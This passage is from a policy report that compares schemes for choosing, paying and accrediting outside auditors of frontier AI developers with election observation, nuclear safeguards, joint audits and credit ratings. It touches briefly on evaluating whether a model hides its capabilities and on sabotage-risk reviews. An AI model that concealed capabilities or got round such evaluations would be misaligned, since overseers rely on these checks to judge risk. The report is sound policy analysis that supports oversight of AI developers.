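The effect on coverage depends on which observers lose access. A parallel vote tabulation with a random sample of 1,500 stations might have a margin of error of about one point. If the authority allows only 300 observers, a smaller random sample still gives an unbiased estimate, but the margin grows to about 2.3 points. If it instead refuses badges throughout one province that has 13 per cent of the stations, the margin hardly changes, but the national estimate will be 2.6 points too low for a candidate whose support there is 20 points higher than elsewhere. The published margin shows readers the loss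 of precision but not this bias, which they will miss unless the group reports where it could not go.

Late accreditation mostly affects which stages of an election a group can observe. A group whose badges arrive the day before the vote can still watch the count, but it has missed the campaign and has probably had no time to train replacements for anyone the election authority rejected. A successful appeal after election day can't restore that coverage.

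Refusals, like those in Zimbabwe in 2000, can also change the range of verdicts. Azerbaijan's government instead admitted so many friendly groups that its critics became a small minority, and it did not have to exclude them. Accreditation based only on documents and deadlines can't prevent this, but reviewing each group's record would give the host government another reason to refuse a critic.

Endorsing the Declaration of Principles is voluntary and gives a mission no right to enter a country. Host governments can also admit missions that have never endorsed it. The Declaration therefore coordinates only the organisations that want to follow it, whereas everyone who needs accreditation must follow the host's rules.

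### Illinois requires audits, and California registers auditors

Illinois became the third American state with a safety law for large AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that the law goes further than those in California and New York because it requires a yearly independent audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit rule to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each developer must publish and follow a safety framework, report on every new model, and send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with these duties and assesses its internal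 controls.

The auditor does not have to test a model. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the developer writes it. OpenAI's framework, for example, has provided for outside evaluation only when it is "available and feasible". An auditor could find that a developer had fully complied with such a promise even if no outsider had examined a given risk.

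On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws on AI auditors. One of them, AB 1405, creates a register, and from 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit without being on it, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI model or system needs to comply with state law. Testing whether a model can write a cyberattack would probably not count unless it was part of such an assessment.

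SB 813 adds an optional, more demanding status, "independent verification organization", which the state can give to auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire an auditor with this status.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Third parties with demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting frontier safety experts | Auditors that register, pay a fee and follow the conduct rules | Auditors that meet criteria the state has yet to write |
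| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The client | The client, if it wants one |
| Who pays | The developer; the fee may not depend on the result | The client may pay reasonable compensation | The client may pay market rates; the fee may not depend on the result |
| Conflicts barred | A financial interest of either party in the other | Interests likely to impair independence; auditing one's own work; seeking a job with the client during the audit | Operational or management dependence on the client; control by the client |
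| What becomes public | A summary and a redacted report | The auditor's registration details | The state's criteria |
| Starting date | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |

Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor but has no register of suitable ones. California will have a register and an expert status, but it does not require frontier developers to hire anyone. Neither state assigns auditors, so developers can still look for a lenient one among those who qualify.

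### What the conflict rules allow

The laws treat the fee itself as acceptable. This is the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat, although there the plants paid far less than a proper audit cost. Illinois and SB 813 forbid a fee that depends on the result, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a similar motive, and none of the three laws limits how many years in a row an auditor may serve the same client. (Gujarat had such a limit before the experiment, and it wasn't enough.)

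Other relationships are harder to classify because the Illinois act does not define "financial interest". A shareholding would clearly count, but a joint business like the one between Anthropic and Accenture might not if neither company owned part of the other. California's AB 1405 would probably cover such a business, because it more broadly bars any business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence.

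AB 1405 also bars auditors from auditing systems or controls that they materially designed, developed or ran for the client. Individuals who worked on the subject of the audit for the client in the previous 12 months are barred too. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final version prohibits seeking or accepting a job only while the audit is under way, so an auditor can start negotiating with the client the day after signing the report.

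In-kind support is another grey area. METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI supplied free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR used the credits on a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. Few evaluators could have paid for that access themselves, so the investigation depended on OpenAI for computing as well as for logs. The credits were not a payment for a favourable finding, however, and METR could hardly have analysed so many records without a capable model.

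### Who gets to read the audit

In Illinois, the auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The report must describe the method, any important departures from the act and any conflicts of interest among the people who did the work.

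Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer chooses the redactions, which must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must describe and justify them as far as it safely can. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy, but the act exempts any full copy they come to hold from freedom of information requests. Unlike METR at Anthropic, auditors have no right under the Illinois audit rules to complain publicly about excessive redactions, and a confidentiality agreement could prevent them from objecting.

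Under AB 1405, the audit report goes to the client, and no one has to publish it. Auditors must list anything within the agreed scope that they did not assess and any important gaps in their access. If the report were published, other monitors could use those lists to decide where to look next. Under SB 813, a designated organisation reports each year to the state agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding, but it does not have to disclose what it found at any particular developer.

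### How SB 813 changed on the way

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that early versions of the law would have had California's attorney general choose private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would at first have given developers a defence against injury claims. In a later draft, it created a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in court but not conclusive.

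Legal protection would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and to seek it from whoever granted it most easily. Without that protection, developers have less reason to look for a lenient certifier, but also less reason to take part at all. They may still want a designated auditor to reassure customers or insurers, though nobody will know how many do until the scheme opens.

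Another draft would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards for auditors. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, one set would have covered minimum legal compliance and a more advanced set would have covered emerging best practice. Under the final law, an existing agency must consider standards that others have published, and each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. This allows more variety among evaluators, but two designated organisations could assess the same model in ways that readers cannot compare.

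The law also sets no date for designating the first organisation. The agency has to publish its application requirements and criteria by January 2028, but an evaluator could meet every condition and still have to wait to be designated.

### Europe's code and the White House accord

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives external evaluators a more direct role than the American state laws do. Developers who sign it agree to have independent outsiders test their models for systemic risks, as well as running their own tests. The developer finds the evaluators. They must have expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect confidential information.

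A developer can go without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter a lot because the field has so few evaluators. Outside evaluators' reports go to the EU's AI Office as part of the developer's report on the model, and the public may see only a summary.

The Code's call for "appropriate" access can be interpreted in many ways. On time alone, Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements that range from no access before release to more than 20 working days. The EU relies partly on evaluators whom developers choose, but The Next Web reports that it also appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026.

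President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's auditor clause, which commits each company to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

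The clause does not define independence, bar conflicts of interest or mention payment. Each company chooses its own auditor, whose reports go to an independent committee of the company's board. None of the accord's four commitments requires the company to publish these reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document does not appoint a common auditor or specify a method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards, which could make their audits more comparable but would leave them in control of the standards they are audited against.

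The accord is also easy to satisfy formally. An "auditor or evaluator" could be an accountancy firm that checks procedures or a laboratory that attacks the model, and these would find very different faults. The law firm Crowell & Moring's commentary *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord is one page long and that Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

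### Standards for laboratories and inspectors

In other industries, accreditation bodies assess testing and calibration laboratories against an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025. Assessors examine a laboratory's staff, equipment, methods and records, and watch it work. The resulting certificate covers only the tests it lists. Laboratories must also estimate the uncertainty of their results and, where possible, compare them with those of other laboratories.

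This last requirement resembles the joint exercise in which government institutes compared their results on GSM8K. Regular comparisons like this would probably improve AI evaluation more than any other requirement in the standard.

ISO/IEC 17025 would be less help with a flawed test. It requires a laboratory to validate any method it invents or modifies, but for an established method the laboratory only has to show that it can carry it out properly. If assessors had treated SWE-bench Verified as established, a laboratory could have gained accreditation by running it correctly, despite the benchmark's faulty checks.

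ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection, in which experts examine a product, installation or process and judge whether it meets certain requirements. This is closer to red teaming or a review of safeguards, where much depends on what the expert decides to try. The standard's 2012 edition divides inspection bodies by their independence:

- type A bodies are third parties with no part in designing, making, supplying or using what they inspect;
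- type B bodies are separate units that inspect only for their parent organisation;
- type C bodies may also design or supply such products, provided they keep the two roles apart.

By analogy, a developer's internal safety team would be type B at best. An evaluator that helped a developer build safeguards and then inspected them could not be type A. These labels would be more informative than the word "independent", which the accord applies to every outside auditor. California's register could include them, because applicants must list their accreditations and the standards they use, but AB 1405 does not require accreditation to either ISO standard.

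### Grading the audit

Even a competent auditor can give only weak assurance with little access. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that grade how much confidence an audit can support. Charnock and colleagues proposed a scale of access levels in the same month, but it describes only the access an evaluator receives.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in the proposal |
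|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice; a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take less on trust and examine a wider range of systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out any materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

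A published level would help readers compare two clean reports. A clean AAL-1 report means that the auditor found no problems in information selected mostly by the company, so two such reports on the same company could both lack the information it left out. The levels do not show whether the auditor looked for the right risks.

The proposal also recommends that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, such as when the model changes. Illinois's annual audit is poorly suited to this, because its report could describe procedures for models the developer had already replaced.

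Evaluators have begun to set their own conditions. According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". They suggest that such standards could save evaluators and developers time in negotiating terms. A common minimum could also strengthen evaluators' bargaining position, as long as they all keep to it. If one evaluator turns down a three-day test as too short and another accepts it, the developer can still report an outside evaluation.

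### Rules in force and rules on paper

Host governments apply their accreditation rules at every election they let outsiders observe, and laboratories in many industries work under the ISO standards. Most of the formal rules for frontier AI have not yet been tested in practice. The first Illinois audits and California's criteria for expert auditors are due in 2028, and the compulsory register is due in 2029. AAL-3 and AAL-4 require techniques that nobody has developed yet.

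The EU Code is further along, because developers have signed it and already commission outside evaluations, though many commissioned them before the Code existed. The accord is in a similar position. Anthropic's arrangement with METR and OpenAI's four agreements came after the accord, but both companies' chief executives had already endorsed embedded evaluators, so these arrangements are weak evidence that the accord changed anything.

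### Who benefits from a minimum standard

Suppose half of all evaluators find 60 per cent of faults and the other half find 20 per cent. If a developer chose an evaluator at random, the average detection rate would be 40 per cent, and excluding the poor evaluators would raise it by 20 percentage points. A developer that wanted a lenient verdict would have chosen a poor evaluator, so for that developer the same rule would raise detection by 40 points. Requiring proof of competence is therefore most valuable when the monitored party chooses its monitor, as it does under nearly all of these rules.

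The calculation assumes that assessors can tell good evaluators from poor ones, and it treats each evaluator separately. An evaluator that finds only one fault in five can still be valuable if its method differs from everyone else's, but a requirement to find at least half would exclude it. Regulators could avoid this by accrediting organisations for particular methods, as under ISO/IEC 17025, and by allowing unusual methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends tiered certificates with endorsements for specialities, and recommends that auditors remain free to choose their methods.

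Costs can also keep newcomers out. California's Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on the auditor register, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If fees covered all of it and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. With 1,000 auditors, each would pay $5,000 to $10,000. The estimate is for an older version of the bill, and the state's general fund might pay part of the cost. The register also covers audits of many kinds of AI system, so the number of auditors may be closer to 1,000. Even then, a five-person nonprofit would find the fee harder to pay than a large firm would.

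AB 1405 gives established accountants a further advantage by treating licensed accountants as meeting its independence and reporting rules if they follow their own profession's standards and cover the required subjects. This saves them from complying with two sets of rules, but skill in checking financial controls does not show that a firm can tell whether a model is hiding what it can do. Illinois addresses that problem by requiring its auditors to have experience of working with frontier safety experts, but this again reduces the number of firms that qualify.

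Efforts to reduce paperwork may also remove useful overlap between audits. SB 813 requires the agency to accept, where practical, audits and assessments that satisfy substantially similar requirements elsewhere. If other states do the same, one auditor's report could serve them all. Developers would save time, but any fault the auditor missed would go unnoticed in every state.

The people who write the standards are not neutral either. Developers gain from lenient requirements, while established evaluators gain from requirements that only they can meet. SB 813's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The accord leaves standards to its signatories. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* and may one day need the accreditation it recommends, though they took part as individuals and their employers did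 not necessarily endorse the proposals. Still, all these people know the subject, and a scheme designed without them would probably be worse.

Removing a monitor requires as much care as admitting one. Under SB 813, the grounds for suspending a designated organisation include conduct that "reasonably calls into question the integrity, objectivity, or competence" of the organisation. This could apply to an auditor who sells favourable reports, but a developer could also cite it in a complaint about an auditor whose findings it disliked. AB 1405 requires the state to give an auditor written notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem before removing it from the register. Under SB 813, the agency still has to write the suspension procedure.

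## How other fields assign monitors, and proposals for AI

California will register AI auditors, but nobody there will decide which auditor examines which risk. In nuclear inspection, company auditing and credit rating, organisations share or repeat one another's work, with different results in each field.

### Two inspectorates at one nuclear plant

Two organisations inspect nuclear plants in EU states without nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and Euratom is the European Union's own inspectorate. Until 1992, Euratom's inspectors did the checks at some plants while the IAEA's watched, and at others the two worked as a joint team.

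In *Safeguards in the European Union*, Thorstensen and Chitumbo describe how much work the IAEA and Euratom duplicated. One fuel plant took up 650 working days of IAEA inspectors' time a year. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples for laboratory analysis and Euratom presumably took at least as many, though about half the total would have been enough. The two organisations were also developing separate video surveillance systems.

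In April 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency and Euratom agreed on a "New Partnership Approach". Its main rule was "one job, one person": one inspector from either organisation did each task, and quality-control checks allowed both organisations to rely on the result. An ordinary reactor would get one full inventory and three shorter visits a year, and a single inspector could make each of the shorter visits. The organisations also shared laboratories, instruments and training, and replaced some visits with cameras and seals.

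Each organisation still drew its own conclusions. Hans Blix, who led the IAEA, told its board that member states would probably accept a partnership but not the agency delegating its tasks. For example, Euratom's staff could install the cameras, but devices on the cameras recorded where the cameras had been, and the two organisations reviewed the recordings together.

The IAEA's inspection effort in these countries fell from about 3,000 inspector-days a year to about 1,200. Two large plants had also shut down, so the new approach accounts for only part of the drop. At one German fuel plant, inspector-days fell from 450 to 65. The IAEA used some of the time it saved to inspect plants in newly independent states of the former Soviet Union, where a first inspection was probably more useful than a second one in Germany.

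Thorstensen and Chitumbo worked for the IAEA, and their figures measure cost, not how many diversions inspectors would catch. When two organisations share a task, one person's mistake can also mislead both. Quality control that repeats a random tenth of the measurements will almost certainly expose an instrument that misreads everything, but it has only a one-in-ten chance of catching a single wrong reading.

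The comparison with AI fails mainly because nuclear material can be counted. A plant's operator declares how much material it holds, and inspectors check the declaration. A developer cannot declare every dangerous ability of a model, so evaluators who divide up a list of risks may all miss a risk that is not on the list. The IAEA and Euratom also have a legal right to enter the plant, and the operator chooses neither of them. Thorstensen and Chitumbo add that the IAEA could extend the approach only to places with the necessary technical capabilities. Euratom had more than 30 years of experience and its own laboratories, which few AI evaluators could match.

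### Two auditors for one company

French companies that publish accounts for a whole group must appoint and pay two audit firms. The firms divide the work, for instance by subsidiary, and review each other's work. Both sign a single report, which must set out any differences of opinion between them.

Research on the results of joint audits is mixed. Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen (2009), in *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement*, found fewer signs of accounting adjustments that inflate profits when at least one of a company's two auditors was a Big Four firm, and fewer still when both were. Every company in the study had two auditors, so the finding is about which pair a company chose and does not show that two auditors are better than one.

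*Are Joint Audits Associated with Higher Audit Fees?* (2016), by André, Broye, Pong and Schatt, compared France, which requires joint audits, with Britain and Italy, which do not. French companies paid more for their audits, and their accounts showed no clear sign of higher quality, as measured by unusual accounting adjustments. That measure is rough, and the countries differ in many other ways, so this is not strong evidence that the second auditor adds nothing.

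A second auditor can make an audit worse, according to a theoretical model in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu, Simunic and Ye, 2014). If a large firm works with a small one, each may free-ride on the other and collect weaker evidence than a single large firm would.

Companies follow common accounting rules, so two auditors largely agree on what correct accounts look like. The auditors also have a complete list of subsidiaries to divide between them. AI evaluators have neither common rules nor a complete list of what to examine. If a law only required two evaluators per model, both could sign off after examining much the same evidence.

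### Rating agencies that borrowers choose and pay

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The company that issues a bond usually chooses and pays the agencies that rate it. For decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business, and many politicians wanted more competition. Competition increased when a third agency, Fitch, expanded in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

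In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) compared industries where Fitch had gained a larger share of the market with those where it had gained a smaller one. As Fitch grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also matched the interest that investors demanded less closely, and became worse at predicting default. One explanation is that a reputation for accuracy is worth less to an agency if a competitor may take its future customers anyway.

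In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) disputed the evidence that competition lowered the quality of ratings. After accounting for lasting differences between industries, they found no link between Fitch's market share and inflated ratings. Fitch may have grown most in industries whose ratings would have been high without it. Neither study found that competition raised quality.

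Rules for combining verdicts can also favour the party that pays. Under the international bank rules known as Basel II, a bank with two different ratings for a borrower uses the worse one, but a bank with three uses the middle one. A third rating can therefore help the borrower but never hurt it. Suppose two agencies rate a bond BB and BBB, so that BB counts. If a third agency rates it BBB, the rating that counts rises to BBB, but if the third agency rates it B, BB still counts.

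Counting only the most critical AI evaluator's verdict would remove this incentive to add lenient evaluators. But it would give developers a reason to invite as few evaluators as possible, so someone else would have to set the number.

Thousands of companies issue bonds and some default, so researchers can check which credit rating agencies predicted best. Catastrophes caused by AI models are too rare for anyone to rank evaluators this way, so a reputation for accuracy is even less likely to keep AI evaluators honest than it is to keep rating agencies honest.

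### Five fields side by side

| Field | Who chooses the monitors | Who pays | Who divides the work | How much they check twice | What happens if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards in the EU | States, by treaty | Governments | The two inspectorates | A little, for quality control | Each can keep its own conclusion |
| French joint audits | Shareholders, usually on the board's proposal | The company | The two firms | Each reviews the other's work | The joint report gives both opinions |
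| Credit ratings | Mostly the borrower | Mostly the borrower | Nobody | Most of it, for a bond with several ratings | Each publishes its own rating; investors or bank rules decide which counts |
| Elections | Each organisation decides whether to come; the host decides whom to admit | Sending organisations and donors | Each mission or coalition for itself | Usually unknown | Separate statements, or a negotiated joint one |
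| Frontier AI | Mostly the developer | Developers, philanthropists, governments, or evaluators themselves | Mostly the developer | Little | Some evaluators can publish; otherwise the developer decides what readers see |

The French auditors and the nuclear inspectors divide the work among themselves and must work together, whereas AI evaluators have no such duty. A developer that chooses the evaluators, pays some of them and divides the work has more influence than a French company or a host government does.

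### A consortium that assigns evaluations

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a new organisation that would take over some of the developer's role. Developers and evaluators would join it, and it would connect them with governments. Part of the case for it is that fewer relationships would be needed. Five developers, ten evaluators and four governments have 110 possible links between the groups, but would need only 19 links to a common centre.

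A developer would apply to the consortium before training a model. The consortium would class the model as "frontier" or "fringe", based mainly on the computing power used to train it. Fringe models resemble an earlier generation that evaluators already understand. Both kinds would have to meet equally strict standards, but only frontier models would need a constant search for unexpected abilities. The most skilled evaluators could then concentrate on frontier models.

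The consortium could assign each frontier model's evaluations to different organisations according to their strengths, and each organisation would recommend approving or rejecting the model. The consortium would also set prices, so it could pay more for work on a risk that too few evaluators had chosen to study. This might have helped with GPT-6 Astra, whose system card reports no outside evaluation of AI self-improvement.

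Gruetzemacher and colleagues see several problems with their plan. Fixed prices could break American competition law unless the consortium got an exemption. They would like to hide evaluators' identities from developers, so that evaluators don't lose future work by rejecting a model, but the field may be too small to keep those identities secret. The consortium could also have no power to enforce its decisions.

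The most serious risk is that developers would try to control any organisation that assigned evaluators to them. If they succeeded, the consortium could become a lobby for them that evaluators could not easily avoid. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest a governing body with varied members, and excluding members with a conflict of interest from decisions. These rules would not stop developers from gaining influence through funding, which the proposal leaves open, with fees from developers as one option. They also suggest a small trial with a few willing evaluators and one developer, which seems a sensible way to find out how serious these problems are.

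The AI Evaluator Forum has brought evaluators together since December 2025. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, its eight founding members include METR, Transluce, RAND and SecureBio. It aims to coordinate on standards, which is a much smaller task than assigning evaluations.

### Nine criteria for who should write a test

Governments could also decide case by case. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from January 2025, proposes nine criteria for deciding who should create a test. A different organisation may run it. The criteria related to the risk include the expertise a test needs, whether it needs classified information, how urgent it is, and how important it is to prevent the harm. Those related to the method include the access to the model, the cost, the technical skill, and how easily others could verify that the test works.

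The first step in deciding who should create a test is to find out which organisations could do it. The second is to ask which of them would be quickest and which are independent enough, given the danger. A capable organisation with a conflict of interest may still be suitable if a government could tell whether its test was any good.

The memo works through three examples.

| Test | Main considerations | Who should create it |
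|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gives detailed help with advanced biological weapons | Classified information, extensive access | Government institutes |
| Whether public information from a model helps people make such weapons | Rare expertise, little secrecy, many possible routes | Several outside groups with public funding, and perhaps developers too |
| Whether a model helps with cyberattacks, judged by its answers alone | Expertise both inside and outside government | Several outside groups with public funding, and perhaps developers too |

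The criteria would probably conflict if applied to AI self-improvement. The developer is the most capable organisation because it has the confidential material, but it is also the least independent. A government institute or an embedded team such as METR's could solve this, but only if the developer gave it access.

The main limitation of the criteria is that they help a decision-maker who already has money to spend or the power to demand access, but do not give anyone either. The memo's partial answer is that government institutes could negotiate access for outside evaluators. It also warns against making one institute responsible for too much, because a cut to its budget could then leave a large gap. If governments describe the tests they want too precisely, evaluators may stop trying anything else.

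### One fund that chooses and pays

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed someone. More than 20 businessmen then founded an association to inspect boilers, which was the beginning of Germany's TÜV inspection organisations. The pooled fund plan published in Tech Policy Press uses that association as its model, because the owners of a dangerous technology paid for shared inspectors.

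Each AI developer would pay a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund. At the suggested 0.05 per cent, a leading company would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million in 2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would have to move to a different developer after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

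If one evaluator costs $300,000 a year, $50 million would pay for about 167 people. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI in January 2026. Contributions from a few companies might therefore pay for all of them, and the field would then be short of skilled people rather than money.

The fund would still depend on developers, who could stop contributing and would still decide what access assessors got. Under the plan, no single developer could reward or punish a particular assessor, and contributions would follow a formula instead of being negotiated each year. That is an improvement, but only a compulsory levy would stop a dissatisfied developer from leaving. Compulsory rotation may also be hard to carry out. If only one or two organisations can test a model for biological risks, there may be nobody to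 replace them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* lists other possible sources of money, including regulators, business customers and insurers. An insurer that covers a developer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to want an accurate assessment. But the proposal does not recommend a payment model, because there is little evidence about which would work. The Gujarat experiment is some of the best evidence, but it did not test central payment on its own.

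### Common outside runners for benchmarks

A narrower proposal concerns the scores that developers publish when they release a model. These scores often look comparable when they are not. For example, OpenAI used 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for several models, while Anthropic used all 500 for most of its models. Anthropic averaged its results across 25 attempts for Claude Opus 4.6 but five attempts for Opus 4.7.

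Under the proposal, nonprofit organisations would run the benchmarks for every developer, with separate specialists for subjects such as coding and biology. A developer would submit a model at least a week before release and request specific tests. The nonprofit would run them in a standard way, and also with the developer's own tools if the developer asked, then publish all the results on release day. ARC Prize already did something similar when it published two scores for GPT-6 Astra.

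Common runners would not fix a faulty benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified. It is also hard to ensure that the model tested is the one the public will get. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that some providers have substituted weaker versions without notice when their systems were overloaded.

Developers may not want to take part either, since each can currently choose the test settings that suit its own model. Supporters of the idea point to Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Manufacturers first complained that no car could get the top rating, but Volvo earned it five months later, and good ratings became a way to sell cars. Euro NCAP also changes its tests and warns buyers not to compare ratings from different periods. The same approach would help when benchmarks become too easy for AI models.

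Car buyers, however, care about surviving a crash, while a company buying an AI model may care more about how well it codes than about whether it could help someone make a weapon. Commercial pressure could therefore lead developers to adopt common coding tests but do little to get the most dangerous abilities tested.

### Separating facts from verdicts

An outside assessment can mean running a test or judging what all the tests show together. Buck, of Redwood Research, calls these "fact generation" and "evidence analysis" and argues that it is not obvious that any organisation should do both. Someone who is good at breaking into computers may not be especially good at judging a developer's whole safety argument.

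The dangerous-capability tests by METR and the UK institute produce facts, while METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk analysed evidence that the company had supplied. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* did both. Buck expects outsiders to produce only a small part of the facts that matter and developers to supply the rest.

This can leave the analyst too far from the evidence. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* points out that people may need to know in detail how a test was created before they can interpret the result. OpenAI found the giveaway label in its protein test by reading transcripts, and an analyst with only the final score would probably have missed it.

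Analysts could reduce this problem by reading some raw transcripts and asking for tests to be repeated. Separation would then have an advantage, because analysts who found a mistake in a test would not be admitting to their own. An organisation that only analyses evidence may also depend less on developers. Buck says Redwood would be disappointed to lose its official relationships with developers but could survive without them. It would, however, have less private evidence to work with.

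A second difficulty is how to judge a developer that provides too little information. If assessors make their best guess, a developer with something to hide benefits from withholding information, but if they mark it down for secrecy, the mark may no longer reflect the actual risk. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers, marked Google down on security partly because it had disclosed so little. According to Buck, some people at Google DeepMind then found the project's ratings less credible. Assessors could avoid this by publishing two marks, one for the risk and one for how much information the developer provided.

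### Should evaluators campaign for evaluation?

Evaluators who call for mandatory evaluation are asking for a law that would bring them work. Leicht, writing when OpenAI's o1 was new, warned that opponents of regulation would use this against them. Some funders supported both evaluators and the policy groups that campaigned for mandatory evaluation. During the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, Dan Hendrycks was involved both in drafting the bill and in Gray Swan, an evaluation company. He later resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost support because of it.

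Leicht proposes separating "doing good evals" from "obligating others to order evals". Evaluators would sell a technical service, and governments or civil society groups with no stake in the business would decide when developers had to buy it.

The drawback is that lawmakers could lose their best-informed advisers. Evaluators know how much time and access a test needs, and people without a commercial interest may not. Evaluators could still give evidence on technical questions without campaigning, just as an engineer can explain how to inspect a bridge without lobbying for more inspections. The line between advice and lobbying is not always clear, but disclosing evaluators' funding would help readers judge the advice.

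Leicht also wants evaluators to become more strictly commercial, with fewer ties to a mission. This part of the argument is weaker, because commercial auditors in Gujarat had no mission and wrote false reports for the plants that paid them. Commercial evaluators would be safer if governments hired them, as Leicht hopes, but developers may remain the main customers for some time.

Leicht also complains that evaluators report alarming results and then nothing happens, which teaches everyone to ignore them. He wants each evaluation to lead to a clear recommendation, such as releasing a model with limits or not at all. Since evaluators may be reluctant to make one, another organisation could combine their results and make the recommendation. This role would suit Buck's evidence analysts.

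### Who has to prove what

Some critics think the whole system of outside evaluation is a mistake. They argue that a company that wants to build something that could kill everyone should have to prove it is safe, whereas evaluation lets the company continue until somebody else proves that a particular model is dangerous. The UK institute has said that its tests are not meant to designate any model as safe.

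The critics add that evaluators are reluctant to object in public because they depend on developers for access and work closely with former colleagues. The evaluators' existence may also reassure politicians who would otherwise pass stricter laws.

The difference between the two rules matters most when tests are inconclusive. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and evaluators reach a correct verdict on 70 of the 100 and no verdict on the rest.

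| | Release unless someone shows danger | Hold back until someone shows safety |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models released | 6 | 0 |
| Safe models held back | 0 | 24 |

The choice of rule also changes developers' incentives. A developer has a reason to offer evaluators more time and better access if an inconclusive test delays the release, but loses nothing by giving them only three days if the release can go ahead anyway. This seems the best argument for moving the burden of proof, and it holds even if most models are safe.

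Defenders of evaluation reply that companies may usually do whatever the law does not forbid, so someone has to persuade lawmakers to change the rule. A government also needs people who can judge proof before it can require companies to provide it. In the United States, a 1938 law required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and a 1962 amendment added a requirement for evidence that the drug worked. By then the Food and Drug Administration had decades of experience.

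The drug example partly supports the critics too, because expertise was not enough without a law. But it suggests that the two sides disagree less about evaluation itself than about what role it should have. Drug companies pay for most of the trials and produce most of the evidence, and a public agency then decides whether that evidence is sufficient. AI evaluators could do the same tests under either rule. Critics have not shown that stricter laws would have passed if nobody had been doing evaluations.

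### Which proposals the comparisons support

Separating evidence collection from judgement has the closest precedent. The IAEA and Euratom stopped repeating each other's fieldwork but continued to draw their own conclusions. Two AI institutes could similarly share one expensive set of test runs and judge the logs separately, as long as they repeated some runs with a different method.

The experience of rating agencies and Gujarat's auditors suggests that developers should not choose their own evaluators. Both the consortium and the pooled fund would take that choice away from them. The fund is easier to start because a few companies could create it without a treaty or a change in competition law. Experience with French joint audits suggests that only requiring a second evaluator would not help much.

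None of the three fields assigns monitors by anything like the nine criteria, so the comparisons provide little evidence about the criteria. The criteria are still a useful checklist for anyone running a fund. Shared benchmark runners would make scores more comparable, but the car safety precedent depends on customers who want the safest product.

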